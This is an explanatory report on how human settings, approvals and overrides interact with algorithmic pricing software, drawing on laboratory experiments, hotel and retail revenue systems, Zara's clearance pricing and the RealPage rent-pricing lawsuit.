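Each seller could charge a whole number from 2 to 10 and had no costs. In each of 50 periods, one customer bought from the cheaper seller, with a coin toss if the prices were equal. The sellers took turns to change their prices. Participants chose a starting price in advance, along with one rule for when they had won the last sale and another for when they had lost it, and couldn't change prices by hand. A rule could keep the price, fix it at some number, or set it relative to the seller's own price or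 the rival's. After 50 periods, participants saw the results and could revise their rules. Each pair played five of these rounds.

Participants also had to choose whether the software would charge the minimum, charge the maximum or leave the price unchanged when a rule gave a price below 2 or above 10. This choice can greatly affect the market price. Suppose both sellers always charge one less than the other. If they stay at the minimum when they reach it, the market price falls to 2 and remains there. If they jump to the maximum instead, the market price repeatedly climbs back to 9 and falls again, averaging about 5.1.

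Hillenbrand and colleagues randomly assigned the pairs to six versions of the dashboard. Every version allowed the same rules and differed only in the advice and ready-made options it offered. The market price is the lower of the two sellers' prices.

| Version of the dashboard | Average market price |
|---|---|
| No help (baseline) | 3.43 |
| Chatbot with neutral advice | 3.52 |
| Warning about price wars | 4.13 |
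| Warning, plus a chatbot that steers users towards higher profits | 4.15 |
| Warning, plus a menu of three ready-made strategies | 4.26 |
| Warning, plus a button for one strategy: start at 10 and match the rival | 5.28 |

Neutral advice made no significant difference, but the other four versions all raised prices. The single button raised them the most, to an average of 54% above the baseline. Adding a chatbot or a menu to the warning didn't raise prices significantly more than the warning alone. Much of the overall effect came from higher starting prices.

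The ready-made options also changed which strategies people used. About 40% of the rules in the version with the button were matching rules, compared with 8% in the baseline. People by themselves rarely built the strategy of undercutting and then jumping to the maximum, but it made up 30% of the rules when it was offered ready-made.

Part of the increase came from both sellers having seen the same suggestion. To measure how much, Hillenbrand and colleagues simulated everyone's first-round rules against those of baseline participants. The version with the button still raised the average price, but by 0.63 instead of 1.85.

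Language models also filled in the baseline dashboard. Llama 3.3, an older model, produced lower prices than the human baseline, while GLM-5 with reasoning on produced higher prices than any human group. When different reasoning models played one another as well as themselves, prices averaged 5.20, close to the result for people with the button.

The participants weren't professional sellers, and the customer always bought something, even at the highest price. Two real sellers who both charged the maximum would lose some customers altogether, so the experiment probably overstates how far such advice would raise prices. It gives stronger evidence that a vendor can influence users even when they are free to write any rule. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't block a vendor's influence on prices, because the vendor influences people's choices.

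### Who chooses the settings in hotel software

IDeaS gives each room type its own price floor and ceiling. In the example in IDeaS's *Pricing* (2021), a standard room ranges from $150 to $300 and an executive room from $300 to $500. The software chooses a price within the range, using its estimate of how each competitor's prices affect demand for that room type.

The software can also propose the settings. IDeaS announced a feature that suggests price floors and ceilings and determines which competitors' prices will affect the hotel's own. The company said this could cut the initial setup from weeks to as little as a day. A hotel that accepts these settings without checking them lets the vendor choose both the inputs and the limits meant to catch a bad result.

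Duetto, a competing system, requires a minimum and maximum price for every hotel and lets them vary by season, according to Duetto's *New Year, New GameChanging Enhancements*. Its users also write pricing rules, such as rules for particular room types or groups of customers. Gostrer (2020), Duetto's director of product marketing, says in *How Controlled Automation Helps Revenue Teams Do More* that these rules influence the system, while the minimum and maximum keep a hotel from blindly following its competitors as their prices fall. Gostrer adds that a chain's head office can set guidelines for a whole brand or region. The manager of a single hotel may therefore be working within limits that someone else in the company chose.

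Vendors don't always separate limits from strategy parameters. Cloudbeds' *Hotel Revenue Management Software* lists target occupancy as a guardrail, along with minimum and maximum rates. Cloudbeds says users of its redesigned system can change all three for many dates at once from the same panel. A manager who sees the target as a safeguard against empty rooms might raise it as a precaution and end up with lower prices all month.

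### Changing a setting safely

The user should write down the current settings and change only one at a time. If a hotel raises its target occupancy and removes its cheapest competitor from the comparison on the same day, the first change pushes prices down and the second pushes them up. The price might hardly move, and the manager couldn't tell what effect either change had.

The next step is to preview the effect before saving. PriceLabs has a preview button, and IDeaS can simulate a changed decision or a different level of demand. IDeaS's *Making a Change Doesn’t Need to Be Risky to Your Business* suggests using these simulations to learn how sensitive the system is to each input. The user should preview quiet, ordinary and busy dates, and check both the recommendation and the final price, because on quiet dates a price floor may keep the change from showing in the final price.

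Past dates are the best test of a new setting if the software can recalculate them, because the hotel already knows how many rooms it sold. If a Saturday sold out at $160 and the new setting would have recommended $150, the change would have reduced that night's revenue. A half-empty night is harder to judge because nobody knows how many more guests would have come at a lower price.

A simulation fills this gap with a forecast, which may be wrong. Quicklizard's pricing software for retailers can project sales and profit up to 56 weeks ahead, but only for products with forecast and elasticity data, according to the company's *How to Use the Price Change Impact Simulation*. If the recommendation depends on the same elasticity estimate, an error in it will make a bad price look good in the simulation too.

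The user can then apply the new setting to a few products and leave similar ones unchanged for comparison. PriceLabs allows changes for a single room type or a group of rooms. But guests choose between rooms in the same hotel, so those who book a cheaper test room may be guests who would otherwise have booked another room there. Holtz and colleagues studied this problem, known as interference, at Airbnb. A hotel can reduce it by changing the setting for all rooms on some dates and keeping the old setting on others, for example by alternating weeks. A setting that covers a whole month, like RoomPriceGenie's target, can't be alternated by week, so the hotel would have to compare months.

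Automation makes it more important to check settings before saving them. In Cloudbeds, new recommendations usually appear within five minutes of a change to the minimum or maximum rate. If Autopilot, the feature that publishes prices automatically, is on, they take effect at the next update. Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* recommends reviewing recommendations by hand for 7 to 14 days before turning it on. Accepting a recommendation during this period locks the price for that room type and date, so Autopilot won't change it. A manager who forgets to unlock those prices won't see a new setting affect them, and may wrongly blame the setting.

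The comparison should use revenue minus the cost of servicing rooms, because a higher target can fill more rooms and still lose money. It also has to run long enough for guests to book. Two weeks of data are of little use for a ski resort where most guests book more than a month ahead. If revenue after those costs rises by 3% with the new setting and by 5% with the old one, the new setting has probably done harm, even though the hotel is earning more than before. The manager can restore the old setting at once, but the hotel still has to honour any bookings it took at the lower price.

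## Approving each recommended price

A person must approve each price the software recommends before customers see it, while the software's settings stay the same. This is worth the effort only if the reviewer sometimes knows something the software doesn't and has enough time to notice when that happens.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The approval screen should show the current price, the recommended price and the percentage change. A recommended rent of $1,917 means little to a reviewer who has forgotten that it was $2,000 yesterday. The screen should also show the number of unsold rooms, the time left to sell them and the reason for the change. A hotel manager who sees "down 8%, two competitors cut their prices" can decide whether those two hotels really compete for the same guests, rather than guess at the reason for the cut. If surcharges or discounts apply after approval, the reviewer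 also needs to see the price the customer will pay.

During clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, software recommended prices to managers and forecast the revenue from each. If a manager entered a different price, the software calculated a new forecast (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023, *Believing in Analytics*). Managers could therefore see how much revenue an override would lose if the software was right. But the forecast leaves out anything that only the manager knows, so even a well-founded override can look like a mistake.

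### Accepting, keeping or overriding

The reviewer can accept the recommendation, keep the old price or type in a different one. The software should record whether the reviewer chose to keep the old price or nobody opened the recommendation, because the price stays the same in both cases.

An override makes sense when the reviewer can name a fact that the software lacks and say how it will affect demand, such as a road closure that will keep guests away. If the software already tracks a competitor, a reviewer who lowers the price because that competitor did may be counting the cut twice. A feeling that the price is too high isn't enough to justify an override, but it is a good reason to check the inputs.

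The reviewer also has to judge how far to move the price. In the invented 100-room hotel from the previous section, the number of rooms sold on an ordinary night is 180 − 0.8 × price, and revenue is highest at $112.50. Suppose the software recommends that price, but the manager has heard that a road closure will reduce demand by 20 rooms at any price. If that is right, revenue will be highest at $100.

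| Price | Revenue if the road is closed | Revenue if the road is open |
|---|---|---|
| $112.50 (recommendation) | $7,875 | $10,125 |
| $100 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| $87.50 | $7,875 | $8,750 |

Overriding the price to $100 gains $125 if the manager is right about the closure and loses $125 if not, so overrides like this one pay only if the manager is right more than half the time. A manager who is right about the closure but cuts the price twice as far, to $87.50, earns no more than the software would have.

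The manager should update a setting to reflect a lasting change, such as a six-month closure, instead of entering 180 overrides. The manager should keep overrides for short-lived changes and give each override an end date.

### Recording an override

The reviewer should write down the reason and the expected effect before the sales come in, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason that fits. A record of the override above might look like this:

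| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rooms and night | All rooms, 12 March |
| Old price | $118 |
| Recommendation | $112.50 |
| Override | $100 |
| Fact the software lacks | Road closed all day |
| Expected effect | 80 rooms sold at $100, instead of 100 |
| End date | 12 March |
| Rooms sold (added later) | 78 |

The hotel never finds out how many rooms it would have sold at $112.50, so it can't compare the two revenues. But it can check the manager's reason. If the closure had made no difference, the hotel should have sold 100 rooms at $100. It sold 78, which is close to the manager's estimate of 80, so the manager was probably right. One night's result could be chance, so it is better to judge a few dozen overrides with the same reason together.

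Companies that forecast demand keep a similar score, called forecast value added, which compares the error in the software's forecast with the error after a person has changed it. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. People's changes typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. Upward changes were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. A hotel could score price increases and price cuts separately to see whether its manager has a similar weakness.

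A randomized test can estimate what overrides are worth. The manager records every override as usual, but the software applies only four out of five, chosen at random, and charges the recommended price on the remaining override nights. The difference in average revenue between the two groups is the estimate. Comparing nights with an override to nights without one would be misleading, because managers tend to override on unusual nights.

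### How long the review takes

Reviewing 480 recommendations takes a full eight-hour working day at one minute each, or 80 minutes at ten seconds each. A manager with other duties is likely to spend closer to ten seconds on each.

In ten seconds, a reviewer can check that the price has the right number of digits, that the change isn't unusually large, and that it doesn't contradict anything they already know about that date. They don't have time to look up a local events calendar, phone a colleague or work out a better price.

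Garcia and colleagues built this difference into their model of the nine hotels. In the model, a manager uses a little attention to look at the recommendation and recall whatever comes to mind, such as the chef's absence. Working out a different price takes further thought, which they estimate requires about ten times as much attention.

Each of those hotels had about 1,500 prices. Checking them all daily at one minute each would take 25 hours. On average, about one recommendation in seven changed on a given day, so a screen that hid the unchanged ones would leave about 210 to check, which would still take three and a half hours. In practice, the managers left most prices alone and did much of the work on certain days. One manager made 47% of the hotel's price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays.

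A reviewer can give some prices more attention than others. In the same 80 minutes, they could spend six seconds on each of 450 recommendations and still have 70 seconds for each of the other 30. Those 30 should be the ones with the most money at stake, or those for dates the manager has heard something about. A more extreme version is review by exception, in which most prices take effect without anyone looking at them.

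### An experiment with advice that people could override

In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are more willing to use a pricing algorithm if they can override it, and how this affects prices. They paired 300 participants as competing sellers in a laboratory experiment in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

Sellers had no costs, and each charged a whole number from 0 to 5. In every round, 60 computerised customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was 4 or less. If the prices were equal, each seller got half the customers. After each round, there was a 95% chance that the game would continue. Participants played five of these games and changed partners at random between them.

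The experiment had three treatments, each with 100 participants. In the baseline, participants set every price themselves. In the outsourcing treatment, they could hand over all their pricing to an algorithm for a whole game. In the recommendation treatment, they could have the algorithm fill in a suggested price each round, which they were free to replace. Participants with access to the algorithm decided at the start of each game whether to use it.

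The algorithm learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms. It starts at 4, the price that earns the two sellers the most together, and stays there as long as both charge 4. If either seller charges anything else, the algorithm drops to 1 and returns to 4 only after a round in which both charge 1.

Undercutting this algorithm lowers a seller's earnings. Two sellers who charge 4 each earn 120 per round, or 240 over two rounds. A seller who drops to 3 takes all the customers and earns 180, but earns only 30 in the next round, when both charge 1, for a total of 210. Participants had practised against the algorithm and seen how much sellers using it earned in an earlier experiment.

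Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the treatment and the game. On average, 53% used it when they had to delegate completely and 82% when they could override it. Use declined over the five games in both treatments.

In the first game, the average market price (the lower of the two sellers' prices) was higher with outsourcing than in the baseline, which had no algorithm. By the final game, the average was highest in the baseline, at 3.12, compared with 2.72 with outsourcing and 2.22 with recommendations.

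With outsourcing, the price stayed at 4 whenever both sellers delegated. But in about half of the pairs only one seller delegated, and that seller earned 57 per round on average while the other earned 95. In 44 of these 127 pairs, the seller who set prices by hand repeatedly undercut the algorithm, charged 1 for a round to bring its price back to 4, and then undercut it again. This reduced the undercutter's own earnings too. Normann and colleagues think these participants wanted to beat the other seller more than they wanted to earn as much as possible. They also argue that sellers who had been undercut became less willing to delegate.

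In the recommendation treatment, both sellers chose to use the algorithm in 62 to 72% of pairs, depending on the game. If they had always followed its advice, they would have earned 120 each per round, but they earned only 69. Some sellers undercut the other when it recommended 4. When it recommended 1, sellers charged more 32 to 43% of the time, depending on the game. This delayed the return to higher prices, because the algorithm wouldn't recommend 4 again until both sellers had charged 1. In one case it went on recommending 1 for 21 rounds.

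An override can therefore do harm even when the price looks sensible at the time, because it can interrupt a strategy that works only over several rounds. Here the sellers lost money and the customers paid less, so a competition regulator might welcome such overrides.

The experiment compares full delegation with advice that people can override. Participants couldn't set a floor, a ceiling or a change limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether approval works better or worse than limits. They also considered only one price at a time, so they didn't face the workload that makes approval difficult in a hotel.

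### Overrides from habit at Zara

Before Zara had pricing software, its managers usually cut a price when the stock was selling too slowly to run out by the end of the clearance sale. They also merged price categories early so that they had fewer prices to set. The software was designed to maximize revenue instead, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. In a field experiment in Belgium and Ireland in 2008, Caro and Gallien (2011) found that the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6%.

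When Zara introduced the software elsewhere, managers often departed from its recommendations, even though their bonuses depended on revenue. In the winter 2010 sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of recommendations, and managers in franchise countries followed 46.4%. When managers in either group departed from a recommendation, they more often set a lower price than a higher one. The median recommendation was no price cut, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

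Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that managers were still following their old rule. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week the stock would take to sell out, and their departures were also larger. The screen may have encouraged this, because its design followed the old reports and prominently displayed stock and the speed of sales.

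A manager could have more than 200 price categories to consider at the start of a sale. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional category in a product group was associated with a 2.6 percentage point increase in the chance that a manager would depart from a recommendation. In franchise countries, it was associated with a 1.5 point decrease. Too many decisions can apparently lead some managers to return to a familiar rule and others to accept whatever the software recommends.

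Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added the measure that the software maximised, clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have brought in at full price. This had no significant effect. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week a year earlier. Adherence, the share of recommendations that managers follow, then rose by about 9.5 percentage points in franchise countries compared with countries where Zara owned the stores. The franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations changed the most, while adherence fell by almost 5 points among those who had followed the most.

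This wasn't a randomised experiment, because Zara changed everyone's screen at once and the managers in the comparison group had asked for the changes. Even so, the results suggest that a number on a screen has little influence on managers until they have something to compare it with.

Greater adherence raises profit only if the recommended prices are better than the ones managers would have chosen. Zara's adherence and revenue measure were both higher in 2013 than in 2010, but the collections and the managers' experience had also changed. The 2008 experiment is better evidence that the software's prices earned more. But it compared two ways of running a sale, so it can't show which individual overrides were mistakes.

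### Whether overrides raise profit

Two experiments in spare-parts retailing measured the effect of people's changes on profit. Both were about stock, not prices, and they had opposite results.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) examines a car-parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from stores. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could override the software and keep a product on sale. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. The merchants' knowledge may have helped with growing products because past sales are a poor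 guide to how those products will sell.

In the other experiment, merchants changed the sales forecasts used by a stocking algorithm. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) found in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that these changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving everything to the algorithm. The data covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. More accurate forecasts didn't always bring higher profits, so a business that scores its managers only on accuracy may reward the wrong changes.

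The two results suggest, but only weakly, that people should correct the inputs and leave the output alone. The experiments involved different decisions, and neither compared the two kinds of change directly. The idea may still be right, because a manager who corrects the forecast only has to know the missing fact, while one who overrides the price also has to work out what that fact means for the price. If the invented hotel's manager could enter "20 fewer rooms" on the approval screen, the software would recommend $100 itself, and there would be no risk of the manager cutting the price to $87.50.

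An experiment also has to last long enough for people to start overriding prices. In *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*, a pharmacy chain let its local managers change prices, but they began to do so only after two months, so a one-month trial would have produced almost no overrides to judge. Once they started, the managers tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

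### Bulk acceptance, fatigue and responsibility

The nine hotels' managers could accept recommendations far more easily than override them. Garcia and colleagues found that when managers changed a price that had matched the software's earlier recommendation, they chose the exact price the software newly recommended 84% of the time. This rose to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%.

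Managers rarely adjusted large changes, which is worrying because mistakes in those would cost the most. Garcia and colleagues' explanation is that a large change gets the attention of managers who would otherwise be too busy to act, but they still don't have time to work out a price of their own. The figures don't prove carelessness, because the large changes may have been right. RealPage's acceptance figures are ambiguous in the same way.

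This gives the vendor a reason to exaggerate. The vendor wants hotels to earn more because it uses their results in its marketing, and managers are more likely to act on a large change than a small one. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software overstated price changes by about 20%, so that if it calculated a rise of 10%, it would recommend 12%. Managers who typed in their own prices seem to have allowed for this, moving the price by only about 0.7% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Managers who clicked "accept" got the exaggerated price. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the algorithm and inferred the exaggeration from a model of how managers responded. If they are right, requiring approval made the recommendations less accurate. A vendor whose software set prices directly would have no reason to exaggerate.

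None of these researchers timed people as they worked through a long list, so the evidence on fatigue is indirect. A business can collect its own evidence by shuffling the list every day, so that the last hundred recommendations are on average no better than the first hundred. If the reviewer accepts 70% of the first hundred and 98% of the last hundred day after day, they have probably stopped checking by the end of the list.

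Approval makes the reviewer responsible for every price, including those they had no time to check. Garcia and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why hotels still use recommendations when delegation might earn more. The person who makes the final decision usually takes the blame for a mistake, while the algorithm's designer largely escapes liability. A manager with ten seconds for each price can't find an error in the demand forecast, so blaming that manager won't prevent similar errors. A business that wants a person to answer for its prices should work out how many that person can check properly, then give them fewer prices or add reviewers.

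### When a few overrides can pay for the review

Approval can be worthwhile even if the reviewer changes very few prices. If the reviewer is paid $25 an hour, checking 480 recommendations at one minute each costs $200 a day. A correct override in the invented hotel gains $125, so two a day cover the cost. Wrong overrides raise the number of correct ones needed. If the reviewer makes ten overrides that each gain or lose $125 and gets six right, the hotel gains $250, or $50 after paying for the review. If only five are right, the gains and losses cancel out and the hotel loses the $200 it spent on review.

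Catching a single error can also be worth far more than $125. When the RepricerExpress fault cut prices to a penny, a person approving each price would have seen the problem within seconds and saved Go2Games nearly £11,000 of stock. But a working price floor would have caught the same error without any labour. The better argument for approval is that managers know things nobody could have written into a limit in advance, such as a road closure the next day.

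How much managers know varies widely. Garcia and colleagues estimate that at one of the nine hotels, about 96% of the variation in the best price came from information that only the manager could obtain. Delegation would have cut that hotel's losses from wrong prices by only 4%, but this was still more than approval achieved. When they changed their model so that reviewing a price was more often quick and easy, approval did better than delegation, provided the manager had enough private information. A hotel whose manager knows the local market well might therefore gain more from a faster way to enter an override than from a better algorithm.

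## How RealPage and other vendors shaped the settings

A user can set limits, choose goals and override prices only with the controls the vendor provides. Users can freely change some settings, like the minimum price for Airbnb's Smart Pricing. Others have a vendor default that users can change, like RoomPriceGenie's 80% target occupancy. The vendor may fix a setting, as Airbnb did when it capped prices after the Los Angeles fires. A few settings are invisible to the user, like the ceiling Amazon applies when a seller leaves the maximum price blank.

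Users can allow for a fixed rule if they know about it, for example by overriding the price when the rule makes it too high. If they can't see the rule, they are likely to mistake its effect for a change in the market.

The lawsuit against RealPage describes how the vendor divided up its settings, but this description remains an allegation. According to ProPublica, RealPage said that its settlement with the federal government included no admission of wrongdoing. Oregon and other states are still pursuing their case. On 2 October 2026, a judge refused to dismiss it, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice. Later that month, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in separate lawsuits by renters, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage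 rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

The table sorts AIRM's main settings, as the Department of Justice describes them.

| Kind of setting | Settings in AIRM | What the landlord could do |
|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Floor plans, sustainable capacity, market seasonality | Choose them for each building |
| Vendor default | Auto-accept limits, list of competing buildings | Change the limits, or ask RealPage to change the list |
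| Fixed by the vendor | Hard floor, revenue protection, sold-out mode, governor, expirations threshold | Override the recommended rent |
| Invisible | Individual leases at competing buildings | Nothing |

The Department says landlords couldn't turn off revenue protection or adjust the expirations threshold. It describes the hard floor, sold-out mode and the governor as built into the software and mentions no way for landlords to change them.

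### The hard floor

AIRM used the rents in competitors' signed leases, after discounts, to calculate a minimum and a maximum market rent for each floor plan. The software never recommended a rent below the minimum, however few people were applying, but it could recommend rents above the maximum. Landlords could see both figures on a chart.

In the invented building from earlier sections, the rent is $2,000 and the landlord needs 13 new leases. Without vendor rules, the software recommends $1,917. If the market minimum is $1,940, it recommends $1,940 instead.

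A landlord who sets a floor can lower it after a slow month, but AIRM's market-minimum floor moves only when competitors' rents do. Suppose a building is short of tenants and charges $2,000, and competitors' rents rise until the market minimum is $2,010. AIRM then has to recommend an increase of at least $10. If the competitors also use AIRM, a higher rent at one building can raise the floor for its neighbours.

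### Revenue protection

The hard floor can make the landlord's target impossible to reach. At an elasticity of −2, cutting the rent by 3% to $1,940 brings in 6% more leases, for a total of 12.7, but the landlord needs 13. The software could still recommend $1,940 to get as close to the target as possible, but under revenue protection it lowered the target instead.

The rule took effect when AIRM predicted too little demand to meet the landlord's leasing target. The software lowered the target, then looked for the rent that would earn the most from the smaller number of leases. In the invented building, it lowers the target from 13 leases to 12. The forecast at $2,000 is already 12 leases, so the software recommends $2,000 instead of a lower rent.

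Leasing fewer apartments at a higher rent is sometimes better. At an elasticity of −0.5, the rent would have to fall to about $1,667 to attract a thirteenth tenant. Thirteen tenants would then pay about $21,700 a month, compared with $24,000 from twelve at the old rent. But at the original elasticity of −2, thirteen tenants at $1,917 would pay about $24,900. In that case the landlord loses money because the hard floor prevents a profitable cut and revenue protection then leaves the thirteenth apartment unleased.

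The Department of Justice describes a case in which a floor plan was already priced near the bottom of its market. AIRM found no rent above the floor that would bring in enough tenants, so it reduced its target number of leases. A RealPage employee called this "true revenue protection mode".

Some landlords thought the software was faulty. In June 2023, one told RealPage that "something in your model is broken", because recommended rents were barely falling in the busy summer season even though the landlord had many apartments to fill. RealPage replied that, according to the model, fewer leases at higher rents would still earn more. The rule was fixed, and this landlord had not been able to see it.

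In May 2022, another landlord complained that AIRM was recommending rent increases despite an expected shortage of leases. The RealPage advisor couldn't turn off revenue protection and suggested lowering sustainable capacity, the landlord's own target for occupied apartments. This would have matched the target to what the software was already doing.

Landlords therefore had less control over the sustainable capacity setting than they appeared to have. They could always lower it, but when the software predicted weak demand, raising it would have made no difference, because revenue protection would have cut the number of leases again. A landlord who wanted a full building at a lower rent had to override the recommendation.

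### Sold-out mode

Once a floor plan reached the landlord's target, AIRM treated it as sold out, even if some apartments were still empty. It then recommended a much higher rent for the empty ones. This makes some sense, since a landlord who has met the target can wait for a tenant who will pay more.

Before 2022, sold-out mode raised the rent to 95% of the highest rent the floor plan had recently achieved. RealPage then changed the rule to 100% of the highest rent among the building's competitors. Suppose the invented building has reached its target by filling 95 of its 100 apartments. The rent is $2,000, the highest recent rent in the building is $2,200, and the highest among its competitors is $2,400.

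| Version of sold-out mode | Calculation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | 95% of $2,200 | $2,090 |
| After the 2022 change | 100% of $2,400 | $2,400 |

The old rule relied on rents that tenants had paid in this building, while the new rule could recommend a rent that nobody had paid there. The Department says that RealPage at least considered changing the new rule because it caused large increases and made prices volatile. In some circumstances, AIRM capped a recommended increase at 5%, which would have spread the rise to $2,400 over four days.

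Ordinary auto-accept at the default limits would still hold a 20% rise for a manager to approve, though partial auto-accept would start applying it.

Lowering sustainable capacity also makes the software enter sold-out mode at a lower occupancy. If a landlord responds to weak demand by cutting the target from 95 apartments to 90, the software will treat the floor plan as sold out while ten apartments are empty.

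### The governor

The governor compared the revenue AIRM predicted from the day's best rent with the previous day's revenue. AIRM recommended the new rent if the predicted revenue was higher, and an average of recent rents if it was lower.

The example below is a simplified governor. It compares rents instead of revenue, defines the "recent average" as the average of the last three recommendations, and leaves out every other rule. The landlord accepts every recommendation, and the rent was $2,000 for the three days before the series begins.

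| Day | Best rent according to the model | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,040 | $2,040 |
| 2 | $1,960 | $2,013 |
| 3 | $2,040 | $2,040 |
| 4 | $1,960 | $2,031 |
| 5 | $2,040 | $2,040 |
| 6 | $1,960 | $2,037 |
| Average | $2,000 | $2,034 |

The model's best rent moves up and down around $2,000 with no overall trend. The recommendation follows every rise in full, but each fall is smaller than the one before because the average includes more of the earlier rises. On the sixth day, the recommendation falls by only $3, although the model's best rent is $80 lower. A landlord who sees only the recommendations cannot tell that the model calculated $1,960 three times.

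This simplified version exaggerates the effect. An average of past rents can't be lower than the lowest of them, so the rent in the example would never fall below $2,000, even if demand collapsed. The real governor compared revenue. By the Department's description, it would allow a rent cut if AIRM expected the cut to bring in more revenue than the day before.

The governor averaged prices when rents were due to fall but let increases through in full. Averaging makes sense because one day's results could be chance, but that applies to good days as well as bad ones. Several landlords told RealPage that recommended rents weren't falling as much as conditions in their buildings or the wider market called for.

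### What rejecting a recommendation left in place

A manager who rejected a recommendation chose only the base rent. AIRM still added a premium to leases that would end when too many others did. The premium was meant to keep a landlord from having many apartments to fill at once, which tends to push rents down.

The expirations threshold influenced when these premiums began. RealPage calculated it from private lease data for the surrounding area, and landlords couldn't change it. They could choose whether to use market seasonality, a setting that also accounted for when competitors' apartments would become vacant. RealPage strongly recommended this setting, and one of the largest US landlords used it at 98% of its properties. If a landlord turned it off, competitors' data still affected the calculation through the threshold.

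Suppose a manager in the invented building rejects the recommended $1,917 as too high and enters $1,900. A new twelve-month lease would end in a month when twelve other leases already end, and the threshold is ten. If the software adds a 3% premium, the new lease costs $1,957 a month, $40 more than the recommendation the manager rejected.

An eleven-month lease that ends in a quieter month still costs $1,900. To offer a twelve-month lease at $1,900, the manager would have to enter a base rent of about $1,845, which would also reduce the rent on the eleven-month lease to $1,845.

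The Department concludes that a landlord who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents influenced by private information about competitors. Counting rejections can therefore overstate a user's control, because the vendor's rules could still change what tenants paid.

A landlord could still offer a discount, such as a free month, after the software had set the rent. RealPage discouraged this too, advising landlords to "eliminate concessions" and instructing leasing staff to quote the exact rent the software gave for the tenant's apartment, move-in date and lease length. A RealPage presentation showed that the share of apartments with such discounts fell from about 30% in 2013 to under 15% in 2023. RealPage's advice may have contributed to the decline, but landlords also offer fewer discounts when apartments are easy to fill.

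### Competitors more than 100 miles away

AIRM chose each building's competitors by looking for similar floor plans and rents nearby. But one prominent client asked why its list included buildings more than 100 miles away, in a different metropolitan area, when suitable competitors were within five miles. RealPage explained that without those buildings, the client's property would be at the top of its market, which would make it harder for AIRM to recommend increases. According to the Department, RealPage had added the distant buildings to give the model more room to raise the rent.

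Suppose a building charges $2,000 and its nearby competitors charge $1,700 to $1,990, so it is the most expensive in its market. Adding a building in a richer city that charges $2,600 to the list of competitors puts the $2,000 building in the middle of the range. If the $2,000 building reaches its occupancy target, sold-out mode would now recommend $2,600 instead of $1,990.

This client discovered the problem because the list was visible. A landlord who never opened the list would have seen only the higher recommendations. The Department gives just one such case, and one case doesn't establish how often RealPage chose competitors this way.

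RealPage could also borrow data from a similar building when a landlord's own building had too little history. One of the largest landlords used these "surrogate" buildings at more than 80% of its properties. Two competitors with similar surrogates would get similar demand estimates and therefore similar recommendations, even if each had chosen its own settings carefully.

RealPage sold another product, Lease Rent Options, in which landlords entered competitors' rents themselves each week. A small number subscribed to an optional feature that supplied rents RealPage had collected by phone.

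### Persuading landlords to widen auto-accept

RealPage's internal guidance was to make sure new clients had auto-accept switched on. RealPage trained its advisors to suggest that landlords who didn't want the feature switch it on with limits of 0%. A person still had to approve every price change at first, but the landlord had agreed to use the feature, and the advisor only had to persuade them to widen the limits.

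According to training material for AIRM, RealPage's longer-term goal was to build enough trust for clients to let auto-accept run "with very wide parameters", which the material equated with accepting all recommendations. Advisors also learned to have an "accountability conversation" with clients who resisted wider limits.

Wider limits can quickly stop being a safeguard. If a landlord raises the weekly limit from the default 8% to 20%, auto-accept could raise a $2,000 rent to as much as $4,147 in four weeks, instead of $2,721.

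Starting with tight limits and widening them as trust grows is a sensible way to adopt automation, much like the trial period Cloudbeds recommends for Autopilot. RealPage's staff, however, aimed for wide limits before they had seen how the software performed in the client's building. The training material is good evidence of what RealPage wanted, but the Department doesn't say how many landlords moved from 0% to wide limits.

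Accepting recommendations was also easier for managers than rejecting them. They could accept many at once, but each rejection required a written reason and could lead to a dispute with a pricing advisor. One client complained that RealPage had almost made it hard to do anything except accept.

The contract for the advisory service also influenced landlords' goals. Landlords agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to encourage it. A landlord could still choose a high occupancy target, but reaching it would count for little under the agreed measure of success.

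### How landlords influenced the software as a group

Landlords could ask RealPage to change rules they couldn't adjust themselves. The company held monthly user group meetings, where landlords discussed possible changes to the software and often voted on them. Five of the six landlords in the lawsuit had also tested AIRM during its development and given RealPage feedback.

In August 2020, an employee of the landlord Cortland emailed other members asking them to support a change in how YieldStar calculated the number of leases a building needed. At a meeting in March 2021, members discussed premiums for lease expirations. A RealPage executive also liked the idea of charging more for weekend move-ins, and a representative of the landlord LivCor supported it.

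Customers of most software companies influence the product this way, and the results often suit them better than the vendor's first version. But many of these landlords competed for the same tenants. A change to a shared rule could affect rents at all their buildings at once, which no landlord could do by changing its own settings.

Competitors also compared settings directly. In January 2018, the director of revenue management at Willow Bridge asked her counterpart at Greystar, another large landlord, how Greystar used auto-accept. Greystar's director replied with its standard daily and weekly limits and the days it used the feature. With those limits, Willow Bridge could work out how far Greystar's rents might move without a manager's approval.

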